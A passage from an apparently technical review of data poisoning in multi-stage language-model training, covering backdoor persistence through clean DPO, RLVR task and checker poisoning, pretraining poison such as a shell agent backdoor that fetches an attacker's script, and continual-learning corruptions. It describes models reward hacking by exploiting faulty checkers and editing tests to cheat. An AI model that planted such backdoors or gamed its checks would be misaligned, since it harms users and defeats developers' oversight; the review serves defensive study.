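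### Suppressed or removed?

If ASR falls to zero after clean training, the backdoor may be gone, or it may still be in the weights and could become active again. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that preference training only deactivates the backdoor, because ASR is high when the preference data is also poisoned. Their two-stage experiments do not establish this, because the poisoned SFT model went straight into poisoned preference training and the backdoor was never inactive. The poisoned pairs may have kept it from disappearing.

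The three-stage pipeline is a better test. The team poisoned the SFT data, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO with a reward model trained on 5% poisoned pairs. In both Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 8B, clean DPO largely suppressed the backdoor, and the poisoned reward model could not bring it back. When the team poisoned the DPO data instead of the SFT data, the backdoor persisted through PPO. Poisoning all three stages also produced a strong attack. A clean middle stage therefore helps, at least if it comes after the poison. Judging from the PPO formula, this may be because the last stage uses the DPO model, not the SFT model, as its starting point and reference. If clean DPO has made harmful answers rare, the poisoned reward model has few to reinforce.

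These results suggest that clean DPO weakened the backdoor more than the word "deactivated" implies, but they do not prove that DPO erased it, since a different kind of later training might have revived it.

Clean training can fail to remove a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and exploitable code when it gave the next. The trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold. Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, did not reliably remove the backdoor. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that only resembled it were less likely to reveal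 the backdoor.

*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (2026) takes the opposite view. It describes how honest updates gradually weaken a backdoor and treats it as eradicated after a certain number of consecutive honest steps. Both outcomes are plausible, because a more thoroughly trained backdoor is probably harder to remove. Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training and built the backdoor deliberately, whereas the SFT attacker in the Qwen3 1.7B experiments had at most 180 records.

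A low attack success rate shows that a backdoor is suppressed, but traces of it may remain. To check for them, a tester can plant a backdoor, apply clean training, and then train the model on a few more poisoned records. If the model relearns the behaviour faster than one that never had the backdoor, some trace survived the clean training. This test works only when the tester knows the trigger. Later sections cover tests of several stages and poison that enters before SFT.

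### Attackers who do not coordinate

The attacks described so far used the same trigger in every poisoned stage, which requires one attacker with access to several datasets or several attackers who agree on a trigger. Sanderson and colleagues also tested separate attackers with different triggers on Llama-3 8B, poisoning 1% of the refusals and either 1% of the DPO pairs or 3% of the reward model's pairs.

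In the DPO pipeline, the clean reward model scored responses without a trigger at 1.14 on average. The SFT trigger lowered this to 0.44 and the DPO trigger to −5.23. With both triggers in the prompt, the scores were close to those for the DPO trigger alone, so the later attack dominated. In the PPO pipeline, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect and the PPO trigger almost none.

The combined results therefore depend on a shared trigger. The evidence does not show that unconnected attackers who poison different stages will strengthen each other's attacks by accident. Defenders have more reason to worry about a single party that can write to both datasets, like the contractor in the example inventory. The inventory should record that connection even when the data arrives under two company names.

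### Poisoned tasks in RLVR

Sanderson and colleagues left out GRPO, which many developers use for RLVR. They call it robust to preference poisoning because it uses no outside preference labels. But someone still supplies the questions, answer keys and checkers, and those could be poisoned.

*Backdoors in RLVR* tests an attacker who adds tasks to the training set but does not alter the checker. Each poisoned task ties a checkable question to a harmful request so that a model earns no reward if it refuses. The researchers added 200 of these tasks to training sets of about 8,000 mathematics, 13,000 science or 10,000 programming tasks, an average of 2%. They trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The paper defines ASR as average success, which suggests one attempt per response. With the trigger, ASR was between 60.5% and 76.3%, compared with 10.7% to 25.8% for models trained on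 clean tasks. Without the trigger, safety scores stayed within one point of the clean models' scores and accuracy on the tasks barely changed, so a developer watching the usual training curves would see nothing wrong.

The RLVR backdoor also resisted two defences designed for language models. On Qwen2.5-3B, they reduced the ASR of an SFT backdoor planted with 200 samples to 28.5% and 23.5%, but left the RLVR backdoor's ASR at 57.0% and 61.0%. SFT still needed fewer samples to plant a backdoor, with about 50 producing a similar effect on familiar prompts.

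The attack's trigger is a long set of instructions, which is a practical weakness because it is easier to find in the data than a short phrase. Even without poisoning, adding these instructions raised the ASR of Qwen2.5-7B from 2% to 18% on one set of harmful requests. The backdoored model reached 59%, so the poison's effect is best measured as the rise from 18% to 59%.

### Wrong answers and faulty checkers

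An attacker gains less by supplying wrong answer keys. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with varying shares of wrong keys. They took the wrong keys from the model's own mistakes, after removing the 16.4% that turned out to be correct or otherwise unsuitable. With every key wrong, accuracy on the three groups of benchmarks was 8.5 to 10 points lower than with clean data. With 10% of keys wrong, the average loss was 1.5 points, so this is a weak availability attack for someone who supplies a small share of the data. Errors can also be common without an attacker. Zhu and Kang checked 600 records from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models were 5% to 12% less accurate when trained on the original records than when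 trained on the corrected ones.

Errors in the checker can do more damage than wrong keys. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and found that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. If a checker accepts wrong answers with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones with probability $\rho^-$, whatever the answers look like, the useful training signal shrinks by the factor

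$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

If $J$ is positive, the model usually still learns, though more slowly. In one experiment, researchers reversed the reward on a random 40% of the questions, which makes $J=0.2$. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

A checker that wrongly accepts a particular kind of answer is more dangerous, because the model can learn to produce it. GRPO has the model write a group of answers to each question and compares their rewards:

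$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answer $i$ more likely when $A_i$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. Suppose the model gets a hard question wrong four times. A correct checker gives all four answers a reward of 0, and the model learns nothing from the question. If a faulty checker accepts one answer because it contains a certain word, that answer gets $A_i=1.73$ and the others get −0.58. The model is then more likely to use the word, and the checker rewards the word again.

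Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such errors on long sums with decimals. They trained two models, of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, and built faults into a correct checker. With moderate random errors, training took longer but ended at similar accuracy. A checker that accepted near misses was passing almost every answer by about step 50, and learning stalled. Two other checkers each accepted any answer containing a certain keyword. One keyword was a polite opening, which the model added to otherwise ordinary calculations, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The other was related to code, and the model began writing code and inventing the code's output. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker.

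The error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. A checker can make few mistakes on the model's first answers and still cause a collapse later, once the model has learned which wrong answers the checker accepts. A developer who tests a purchased checker only once, on a fixed sample, could miss this. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the checker's errors on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, and recording a trusted reward alongside the training reward. If the training reward rises while the trusted one stalls or falls, the model is probably exploiting an error in the checker.

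Egashira and colleagues planted these faults to study accidental errors, but a malicious supplier could plant the same ones. Exploitable faults also occur in real training sets. Rajan, in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), looked for programming tasks whose tests accept a repair known to be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that he found such repairs for at least 25% of the tasks he sampled from R2E-Gym, a training set in which the tests determine the reward.

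Not every such fault affects the finished model. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi trained a model with a programming test suite that accepted some wrong solutions. They report that this raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate tests by only 0.20, and that the problem did not grow over 800 steps. The model apparently found no general way to exploit the faulty tests. An attacker would try to plant a fault that is easier to exploit, so results from accidental faults may underestimate the risk.

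When no simple program can check an answer, some developers use another language model as the judge. The judge is also a trained model, so someone may have poisoned its data, a risk that RLVR seemed to avoid. Judges can also be easy to fool without any poisoning. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training against a judge collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers that the judge accepted. Additional training for the judge prevented these collapses, but a new search still found inputs that fooled it.

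### SFT data that affects later RLVR

SFT can also prepare a model to exploit faults in RLVR, even without an attacker. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa and colleagues gave models an arithmetic puzzle and let them edit the file that tests the solution, so a model could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by changing the test. Gupta and Joshi report that the team first ran SFT on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six models, both from the Qwen family, began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Without this SFT, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their real performance levelled off. With so few models, the experiment is weak evidence of how often SFT causes cheating, but it suggests that a few bad examples can make the outcome worse. As in the PPO results, SFT introduces a behaviour and reinforcement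 learning then rewards it.

Developers often buy such worked examples. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) lists vendors, public repositories, human annotators and other models among the sources of training records for AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating software. A developer who uses RLVR should therefore add the suppliers of worked examples to the inventory and give questions, answer keys, test suites and judges their own entries.

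If outsiders also run part of the training, they can poison the model's answers directly. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) examines GRPO on a network of computers with different owners, where each computer generates answers that the others train on. As a defence, every participant checks whether its own copy of the model could plausibly have produced each token it receives. This check stopped two of the four attacks but failed against false arithmetic, because a wrong number can be a plausible next token. It also requires all participants to run the same model.

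Some of these problems are easier to fix in the data than during training. Khalifa and colleagues removed the inherited cheating by keeping only worked examples that had really solved the puzzle. Egashira and colleagues tried correcting a faulty checker during training. Using a correct checker every tenth step prevented accuracy from levelling off early, but preventing a collapse required one every second step, and even then the model kept using the keyword.

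## Pretraining poison that passes through clean later stages

Developers usually check their SFT and preference data more carefully than their pretraining text, which is too large for anyone to read. Experiments that poison only the pretraining data show that clean later stages remove some of the resulting behaviours but leave others almost untouched, so careful checks on the later data are not enough.

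### Which behaviours survive

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether pretraining poison persists through clean later stages. They trained OLMo models from scratch in five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the data for a full OLMo run. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens and consisted of user-assistant conversations inserted at random positions. Each poisoned model was trained on poison for one of four behaviours. The team then ran clean SFT and clean DPO for helpfulness and safety, using HH-RLHF as the safety data.

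| Behaviour | Trigger | Measure | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Share of responses that a second model rates as very improbable text | Up to 100% |
| Repeating a confidential prompt | Yes | Share of the prompt leaked, best of ten attempts | Above 1 billion parameters, more leaked than when a hand-written attack targeted clean models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | Share of responses that a safety classifier marks as unsafe | No consistent difference from clean models |
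| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Whether the attacker's answer has a higher probability than the alternative | Consistent shift towards the attacker's answer |

The team calls an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after DPO, which is a lenient standard. The gibberish result easily meets it. The result for products and facts is harder to interpret because a shift in probability between two prepared sentences does not show what a chatbot would write in its own words.

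Clean training did not fully restore the models with the harmful-compliance backdoor either. They were no less safe than clean models, but the trigger often made their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models were too weak to learn such a complex pattern. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged only 51% on eight benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained version. A more capable model might therefore have kept the backdoor.

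The team also tried smaller amounts of the gibberish poison. 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001% still had a clear effect after DPO. The team did not test smaller amounts for the other behaviours, so the 0.001% result is weak evidence of how much poison a false belief would need. In Graf and colleagues' comment-section experiments, most of the bias from 0.001% poison disappeared after clean SFT.

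### A fixed number or a fixed share of documents

If an attack needs a share $p$ of a corpus of $D$ tokens, and each poisoned document has $L$ tokens, the attacker must supply

$$N=\frac{pD}{L}$$

documents. The attacker's work then grows with the corpus, which would help to protect the largest models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption and found that it was wrong for a gibberish backdoor.

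They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in total. They then measured the rise in perplexity, a score that goes up as text becomes less probable, and counted a rise above 50 as success.

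The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents totaled about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack had required 0.1% of the largest corpus, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack success rate (ASR) depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. For $\beta$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$, the team fitted

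$$\mathrm{ASR}\approx 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

According to this formula, a dataset of 100,000 examples requires only three or four more poisoned examples than a dataset of 1,000 to reach the same ASR. The team cautions that many other formulas would fit the data about as well, so this one should not be used to predict results for much larger datasets.

A defender who limits each supplier only to a percentage of the data could therefore let through enough poison for an attack. One percent of a million records is 10,000, far more than these attacks needed. The number needed is not always 250, however, and it depended on the learning rate. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and a different backdoor, which switched the answer's language, it fell from 90 examples to 20 when the team raised the learning rate sixteenfold. It probably also depends on the behaviour the backdoor triggers.

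The near-constant number applies to poison spread evenly through training. When the team put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed eventually reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero. In a multi-stage pipeline, pretraining poison always comes before the clean stages, so the number of documents that plants a backdoor during pretraining may be too small to keep it in the finished model.

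Souly and colleagues did not apply SFT or preference training to their 72 models, and they state that they have not assessed whether such backdoors survive realistic versions of these stages. Hu and colleagues nevertheless cite the work as evidence that backdoors survive SFT and DPO. The only test of that kind by Souly and colleagues suggests the opposite. They planted the language-switching backdoor in the partly trained Pythia-6.9B, so that the trigger made the model continue English text in German. They then trained the model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and ASR fell almost to zero.

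### A backdoor in a command-line agent

Hu and colleagues tested a more harmful behaviour in an agent that answers requests by writing shell commands. The backdoor makes the agent write a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so the harm can change after training ends.

The team trained models with the Qwen3 design from scratch at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens from a public web corpus. In the main experiments, 0.1% of the tokens were poison, or about 500,000 short documents, judging from the counts the team gives for lower rates. The data in all later stages was clean. SFT used about 150,000 examples, nearly half of them about command-line work, and DPO used 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers. The last stage, reinforcement learning with GRPO, used 200 command-line tasks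 that software could check.

A rare string of symbols triggered one version of the backdoor. An attacker would have to plant that string in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Ordinary file paths containing a certain company's name triggered the other version, and a user at that company might type such a path without any action by the attacker.

For each trigger, the team wrote about 1,000 new prompts and collected 32 responses to each. Under the 32-attempt measure, a prompt counts as a success if at least one response contains the malicious command. The single-attempt measure is the share of all responses that contain it. The team did not run the commands, but a language model judged that nearly all of a sample would have worked. The table shows averages over three training runs of the 4-billion-parameter model.

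| Trigger | Attempts | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 32 | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Ordinary text | 1 | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 32 | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string | 1 | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

The 32-attempt figure is relevant to an attacker who can wait for many users to encounter the trigger. For one user making one request, the risk is about one in two with ordinary text and one in 55 with the rare string. Models trained without poison never produced the command. The poisoned models, after the clean stages, produced it in at most 0.06% of responses to prompts without the trigger.

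The two measures together also show how unevenly the rare-string backdoor worked. In one of the three runs, the finished model produced the command in 3.96% of single attempts. If every prompt had carried that same risk, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts would have been

$$1-(1-0.0396)^{32}\approx 73\%$$

The actual figure was 20.0%, so the successes came from a minority of prompts. A tester with a fixed number of attempts should therefore try many different prompts instead of repeating a few.

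The ordinary-text trigger worked equally well on file paths that never appeared in the poison. After SFT, the 32-attempt rate was 92.0% on new paths and 92.2% on familiar ones. A blocklist of the paths found in poisoned documents would therefore give little protection. However, a company that tests an agent with realistic requests from its own systems might set off such a backdoor by accident, which is very unlikely if the trigger is a rare string.

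Poisoned documents that stated the association in ordinary prose were also much more effective than example conversations that demonstrated it. With the ordinary-text trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model ended at 92.7% for prose and 3.2% for demonstrations. Hu and colleagues suggest that prose teaches something like a fact, which the model can apply in any format, while a demonstration teaches a response that clean conversations overwrite. This explanation is conjecture, and the prose documents also came in a wider range of styles. Searching a crawl for text laid out like a chat would therefore miss the more effective poison. Because the agent has to issue the command whatever the trigger was, the team recommends restricting what an agent may run and asking a person to confirm risky commands.

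### Less poison

Hu and colleagues also lowered the share of poison for the 4-billion-parameter model whose trigger was the rare string, with one training run at each level. After GRPO, the 32-attempt rate was 20.0% with 0.1% poison, 0.8% with 0.01%, and 1.4% with 0.0005%. The last rate represents 14 prompts in 1,000, and about 22 responses in 32,000. The same tasks without the trigger produced no such responses, so the backdoor probably survived, but one run is not enough to tell how often it would. The smallest dose most likely had a higher rate than one twenty times larger by chance, as Hu and colleagues also say.

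The paper's abstract reports the 92% result and the survival at 0.0005% in one sentence, but they come from different triggers. With ordinary text, the only lower dose the team tried at this size was 250 documents, which had no effect. That dose failed in all five runs that used it, across the three sizes.

This conflicts with Souly and colleagues less directly than it might seem. The agent documents averaged about 200 tokens and the gibberish documents 1,680, so 250 agent documents contain far less text than 250 gibberish documents. The dose of 2,500 agent documents is closer in total tokens. The agent models also had to learn a specific command and retain it through three clean stages, while the gibberish models learned a simpler behaviour and had no later stages.

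### The effect of model size

In the main agent experiments, models of all three sizes trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison, so the comparison isolates the effect of model size fairly well. The table gives the rates after GRPO, with the lowest and highest of the three runs in brackets.

| Parameters | Ordinary text, 32 attempts | Ordinary text, 1 attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts | Rare string, 1 attempt |
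|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

The trend is strong for ordinary text but uncertain for the rare string, where the ranges overlap and there are only three runs per size.

One of the additional runs doesn't fit the pattern. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 rare-string documents reached 20.8%, while the 4-billion-parameter model with the same number of documents in 100 billion tokens reached 0.8%. The smaller model's result was also higher than those of all three main runs of its own size, which had about ten times as many poisoned documents. Chance differences between runs may fully explain this, but if so, they are large enough to hide or imitate an effect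 of model size.

Other studies found a weaker relationship between model size and vulnerability to poisoning. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, larger models leaked more of their prompts, but size had no clear effect on the other behaviours. Souly and colleagues found that the same number of poisoned documents worked at every size, even though larger models saw more clean text. Larger models may learn more from each poisoned document, which would roughly offset the extra clean text. The evidence gives no reason to expect a large model's size to protect it.

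### Backdoors that appear only after a later stage

A developer who tested the 4-billion-parameter agent straight after pretraining could easily have approved it. With the rare string, the 32-attempt rate was 0.4%. With ordinary text it averaged 30.2%, but one run was at 85.0% and the other two were below 5%. After SFT, the rate was above 80% in every run.

Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the chat template, the fixed layout that separates the user's words from the agent's. The test prompts used that layout, so the model rarely answered them as an agent would. SFT taught it the layout and how to write commands on request, so the association it had learned from the poison could then affect its answers. The SFT data itself contained no poison, so an auditor who checked only that data because the problem appeared at that stage would find nothing.

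Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the poisoning at any stage. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After GRPO, the models poisoned with prose chose the right first word of a command in 67.2% of cases, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. They wrote exactly the expected command in 11.5% of cases, compared with 11.9% for the clean model.

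Some behaviours cannot be tested for early, even in principle. Souly and colleagues point out that a pretrained model normally continues a harmful request with harmful text, since it has not learned to refuse. A backdoor that disables refusals therefore has no effect to detect at that stage. They chose gibberish and language switching for their experiments partly because both are visible during pretraining.

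An auditor who receives a pretrained model can get around this by giving a copy a short round of clean SFT in the intended product's format and testing that copy. In the agent experiments, most of the effect was present after SFT, and DPO and GRPO changed it little. The auditor still needs the trigger, or prompts close enough to it to set off the poisoned behavior.

In Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiments on Pythia, strings that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor just after poisoning. During further clean pretraining, the model soon stopped reacting to these strings, while the true trigger lost its effect only slowly. Testing with similar strings may therefore work better on an early checkpoint, provided the backdoor behaviour is already visible there.

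### Why clean training removed one backdoor and left another

Clean DPO reduced the attack success rate of Sanderson and colleagues' SFT backdoor to near zero, but it left the agent backdoor almost unchanged. Both teams took their preference pairs from the safety comparisons in HH-RLHF, so the quality of the clean data is unlikely to explain the difference.

A likely explanation is that the clean data overlapped more with one planted behaviour than with the other. Sanderson and colleagues planted compliance with harmful requests, and the safety comparisons rank more and less harmful answers, often to requests of that kind. In the previous section's DPO formula, these pairs make $\Delta$ strongly negative, which lowers the odds of complying. No pair compares a malicious download command with a correct answer to a server maintenance request, so for those requests $\Delta$ probably stays near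 zero and the odds stay where SFT put them.

The best support for this comes from Zhang and colleagues, who gave all their poisoned models the same SFT and DPO. The safety data directly opposed harmful compliance, the only behaviour that did not measurably survive. In Souly and colleagues' test, the German questions with English answers also directly opposed the planted behaviour, and 2,000 examples were enough to remove it.

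Overlap cannot be the whole explanation. When Souly and colleagues put the poison at the start of fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, later training on up to 100,000 harmless, unrelated instructions eventually removed the backdoor. The agent models went through five passes over a larger SFT dataset at a similar learning rate, but their backdoor emerged instead of fading. The Llama model had learned to refuse before it was poisoned, while the agent models had no clean version to return to. Clean training may therefore have restored the Llama model's earlier behavior, though this explanation is also conjecture.

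The amount and form of the poison also differed. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned at most 180 SFT records in the experiments where clean DPO left an ASR of zero, while the agent corpus contained hundreds of thousands of poisoned documents spread over all of pretraining. The poisoned SFT records were demonstrations, which also did badly in the agent experiments.

The choice of measure explains part of the contrast, but only with the rare string. Sanderson and colleagues appear to have allowed one attempt on each of 250 prompts. At the agent's single-attempt rate of 1.8%, that would produce four or five successes, which a reader might well call near zero. With ordinary text the rate was 50.9%, which any reasonable test that included the trigger would detect.

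No experiment has separated these causes. A direct test would plant the same behaviour with the same number of records, once during pretraining and once during SFT, and then apply identical clean training. Until someone runs that test, operators can't conclude that pretraining poison is always harder to remove. It is safer to assume that clean training removes behaviour it contradicts but may leave behaviour outside its subject matter.

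### Larger models and midtraining

Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as their largest one, because the attack success rate was still rising with size at 4 billion parameters. This is an extrapolation. Souly and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters but stopped after pretraining, and Zhang and colleagues trained models of at most 7 billion parameters on a small part of a normal corpus. Commercial developers also use much more data in the later stages than 9,369 preference pairs and 200 reinforcement learning tasks. More capable models may retain rare associations better, while longer clean training may weaken them, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger at full scale.

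The effect of midtraining, the run on selected data between pretraining and SFT, is also unknown. Hu and colleagues left this phase out and named it as an open question. In the Pythia experiments, continued clean pretraining slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the team had mixed in the poison. Olmo 3's midtraining uses 100 billion tokens, as many as the agent models' entire pretraining, so it could weaken a backdoor considerably. But midtraining data contains many questions with answers, which might teach the model to act on a planted association before SFT begins.

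No one has reported what happens when the same attacker poisons both pretraining and a later stage. Sanderson and colleagues list this combination as future work. Their results for SFT and preference training suggest that a weak backdoor from the pretraining crawl could matter more if later data reinforced it, so even one with an attack success rate of 1% is not necessarily harmless.

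## What one poisoned batch does to a model trained in sequence

In the pretraining experiments, the poison was mixed with far more clean text. In a stream, one supplier may provide all the data for an update, so the same poisoned records can do more damage.

A single training step shows why. If a share $p$ of the data is poisoned, the average change in the weights is

$$-\eta\left[(1-p)\,g_{\text{clean}}+p\,g_{\text{poison}}\right]$$

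where $\eta$ is the learning rate and each $g$ is a gradient, the direction in which the error on that data rises fastest. Suppose a classifier learns ten equally large classes and an attacker controls one of them. In *joint training*, which uses all the classes at once, $p$ is 0.1. If the poison makes the model worse at the other nine classes, $g_{\text{clean}}$ grows and moves the weights back. If the developer trains on two classes at a time, $p$ is 0.5 while the model learns the poisoned pair, and the clean half covers only one class. No data from the other eight classes opposes the poison. The continual learning penalty still limits the change, but it is a weaker safeguard than correctly labelled examples.

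### Ordinary image corruptions in one task

Pawlak and colleagues measured this damage using the ill-informed supplier described earlier as the attacker. The supplier has the data for one task but cannot see the model. It applies standard image corruptions, such as blur, noise or lower contrast, and leaves every label correct. This is a clean-label availability attack, and it requires no optimisation and no knowledge of machine learning beyond public code.

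The simplest experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The team split it into five tasks of two classes each, and the attacker blurred the images in one or both classes of task 3. The team trained one model on all the tasks together and others on the tasks in sequence, using two methods that keep no old images. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in the model's outputs for old classes, measured on the new images. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to individual weights, more heavily for those that mattered more to earlier tasks.

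The table gives percent accuracy on clean test images at the end of training, averaged over five runs. The brackets show the change in percentage points from a run without poison.

| Training | Blurred classes | Earlier tasks | Task 3 | Later tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | None | 93.4 | 93.6 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Joint | One | 93.8 (+0.4) | 46.2 (−47.4) | 92.7 (+0.3) | 83.8 (−9.3) |
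| Joint | Both | 94.1 (+0.7) | 0.1 (−93.5) | 93.1 (+0.7) | 74.9 (−18.2) |
| LwF | None | 62.3 | 50.2 | 63.9 | 60.5 |
| LwF | One | 43.8 (−18.5) | 41.9 (−8.3) | 50.2 (−13.7) | 46.0 (−14.5) |
| LwF | Both | 59.1 (−3.2) | 39.9 (−10.3) | 65.4 (+1.5) | 57.8 (−2.7) |
| EWC | None | 11.6 | 20.0 | 24.0 | 18.2 |
| EWC | One | 3.7 (−7.9) | 16.7 (−3.3) | 24.9 (+0.9) | 14.8 (−3.4) |
| EWC | Both | 15.0 (+3.4) | 4.2 (−15.8) | 29.5 (+5.5) | 18.6 (+0.4) |

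With one class blurred, joint training confined the damage to task 3, the poisoned task, while LwF lost more on the earlier and later tasks than on task 3. Pawlak and colleagues conclude that poisoning has more severe consequences in continual learning than in joint training. The damage does spread to more tasks in continual learning, but the total loss is not always larger. When both classes were blurred, the joint model lost 18.2 points overall and the LwF model lost only 2.7.

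This probably depends on which classes the model can tell apart by blur. In joint training, only task 3 has blurred images, so blur becomes a near-perfect sign of its classes and the model stops recognising sharp photographs of them. In sequential training, when every image in task 3 is blurred, blur doesn't help separate its two classes, so the model still has to learn what they look like. When only one class is blurred, an attack Pawlak and colleagues call a bait, the model can separate the two by blur alone. On clean test images, the baited model almost never predicted the class that had been blurred and predicted the sharp one far too often, including for images from other tasks. In joint training, sharp photographs of the other eight classes would have corrected that bias at every step.

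Performance on later tasks also drops even though their own data is clean, and the reason is less clear. Pawlak and colleagues suggest that the false cue interferes with later learning. The LwF penalty may add to this by preserving the errors from task 3.

The EWC results are mixed and inconclusive. Random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, and EWC reached only 18.2% without any poison, so it had little accuracy to lose. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, EWC averaged 33.9% on clean data and lost between 1.0 and 3.1 points with poison.

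Whether blurring half the classes did more harm than blurring them all depended on the setting. With LwF on CIFAR-100, the model lost 7.4 points on later tasks when five of the poisoned task's ten classes were blurred, compared with 1.1 when all ten were. But the loss over all tasks was similar, at 8.9 points for half the classes and 9.7 for all of them. On Tiny ImageNet, where the poisoned task had twenty classes, blurring them all did more harm to both earlier tasks (10.5 points, compared with 5.5 for half) and later ones (7.3, compared with 3.9). A defender therefore has to look both for deliveries that differ as a whole from other suppliers' data and for odd differences between classes within one delivery.

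### How much of the task the attacker must corrupt

This attack requires far more poisoned data than the few hundred documents attackers needed to plant a backdoor in a large pretraining corpus. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, corrupting every image in half of the task's classes meant corrupting 5% of the whole dataset. When Pawlak and colleagues corrupted 80% of those images, or 4% of the dataset, the attack was much less effective. When less than about 90% of a class was corrupted, even the strongest corruption made little difference. Above that level, milder corruption was enough, although the mildest had almost no effect on other tasks.

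A plausible explanation is that a few sharp images of a class are enough to keep the model from using blur to identify that class. If so, the attack works only for a supplier who provides nearly all the examples of some class. Buying part of each class from a second, independent supplier would make the attack much harder, even if the developer doesn't know which supplier is dishonest. The attack was also weaker when it used several corruptions at once, so an attacker cannot easily hide it by varying the corruption.

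Tuning the continual learning penalty is a poor defence because it shifts the damage between earlier and later tasks. Raising LwF's penalty tenfold increased the loss on earlier tasks from 3.1 to 7.1 points and reduced the loss on later tasks from 12.6 to 7.4. With a stronger penalty, the model has more old knowledge to lose but learns less from the poison.

Poison in the first task did the most harm, because the model started from false patterns and struggled to learn useful ones later. This is also the easiest case to prevent, since developers usually have more control over the first task's data than over later deliveries.

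### Why a test of the new task can miss the damage

Developers normally hold back part of the data as a validation set and measure accuracy on it after training. In a stream, the validation set usually comes from the same delivery as the training data. If the supplier blurred one class, the held-back images of that class are blurred too, and a model that relies on blur classifies them correctly. Pawlak and colleagues found that accuracy on such a validation set stayed reasonable under all their attacks, while accuracy on clean images of the same classes was much lower. A slightly low validation score would not look suspicious, because the developer does not know how hard a new task should be.

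A clean test set for the new task would help in some cases but not all. In the EWC run with one blurred class, accuracy on clean images of task 3 was 40.6% straight after training, compared with 34.3% in the clean run. A developer who tested only the new task would have missed that accuracy on the earlier tasks had fallen from 22.2% to 6.3%.

Developers need old data to test whether a model still performs well on old tasks. Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* that developers often adopt continual learning precisely because memory or privacy limits prevent them from keeping that data, so they can measure accuracy only on the current task. If memory is the limit, they can still keep a small test set for each task, which takes far less space than the training data. Strict deletion rules may prohibit even that, and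 developers would then need checks that examine the change in the model itself, such as the one Pawlak and colleagues propose.

### Attacks that make a model forget a chosen task

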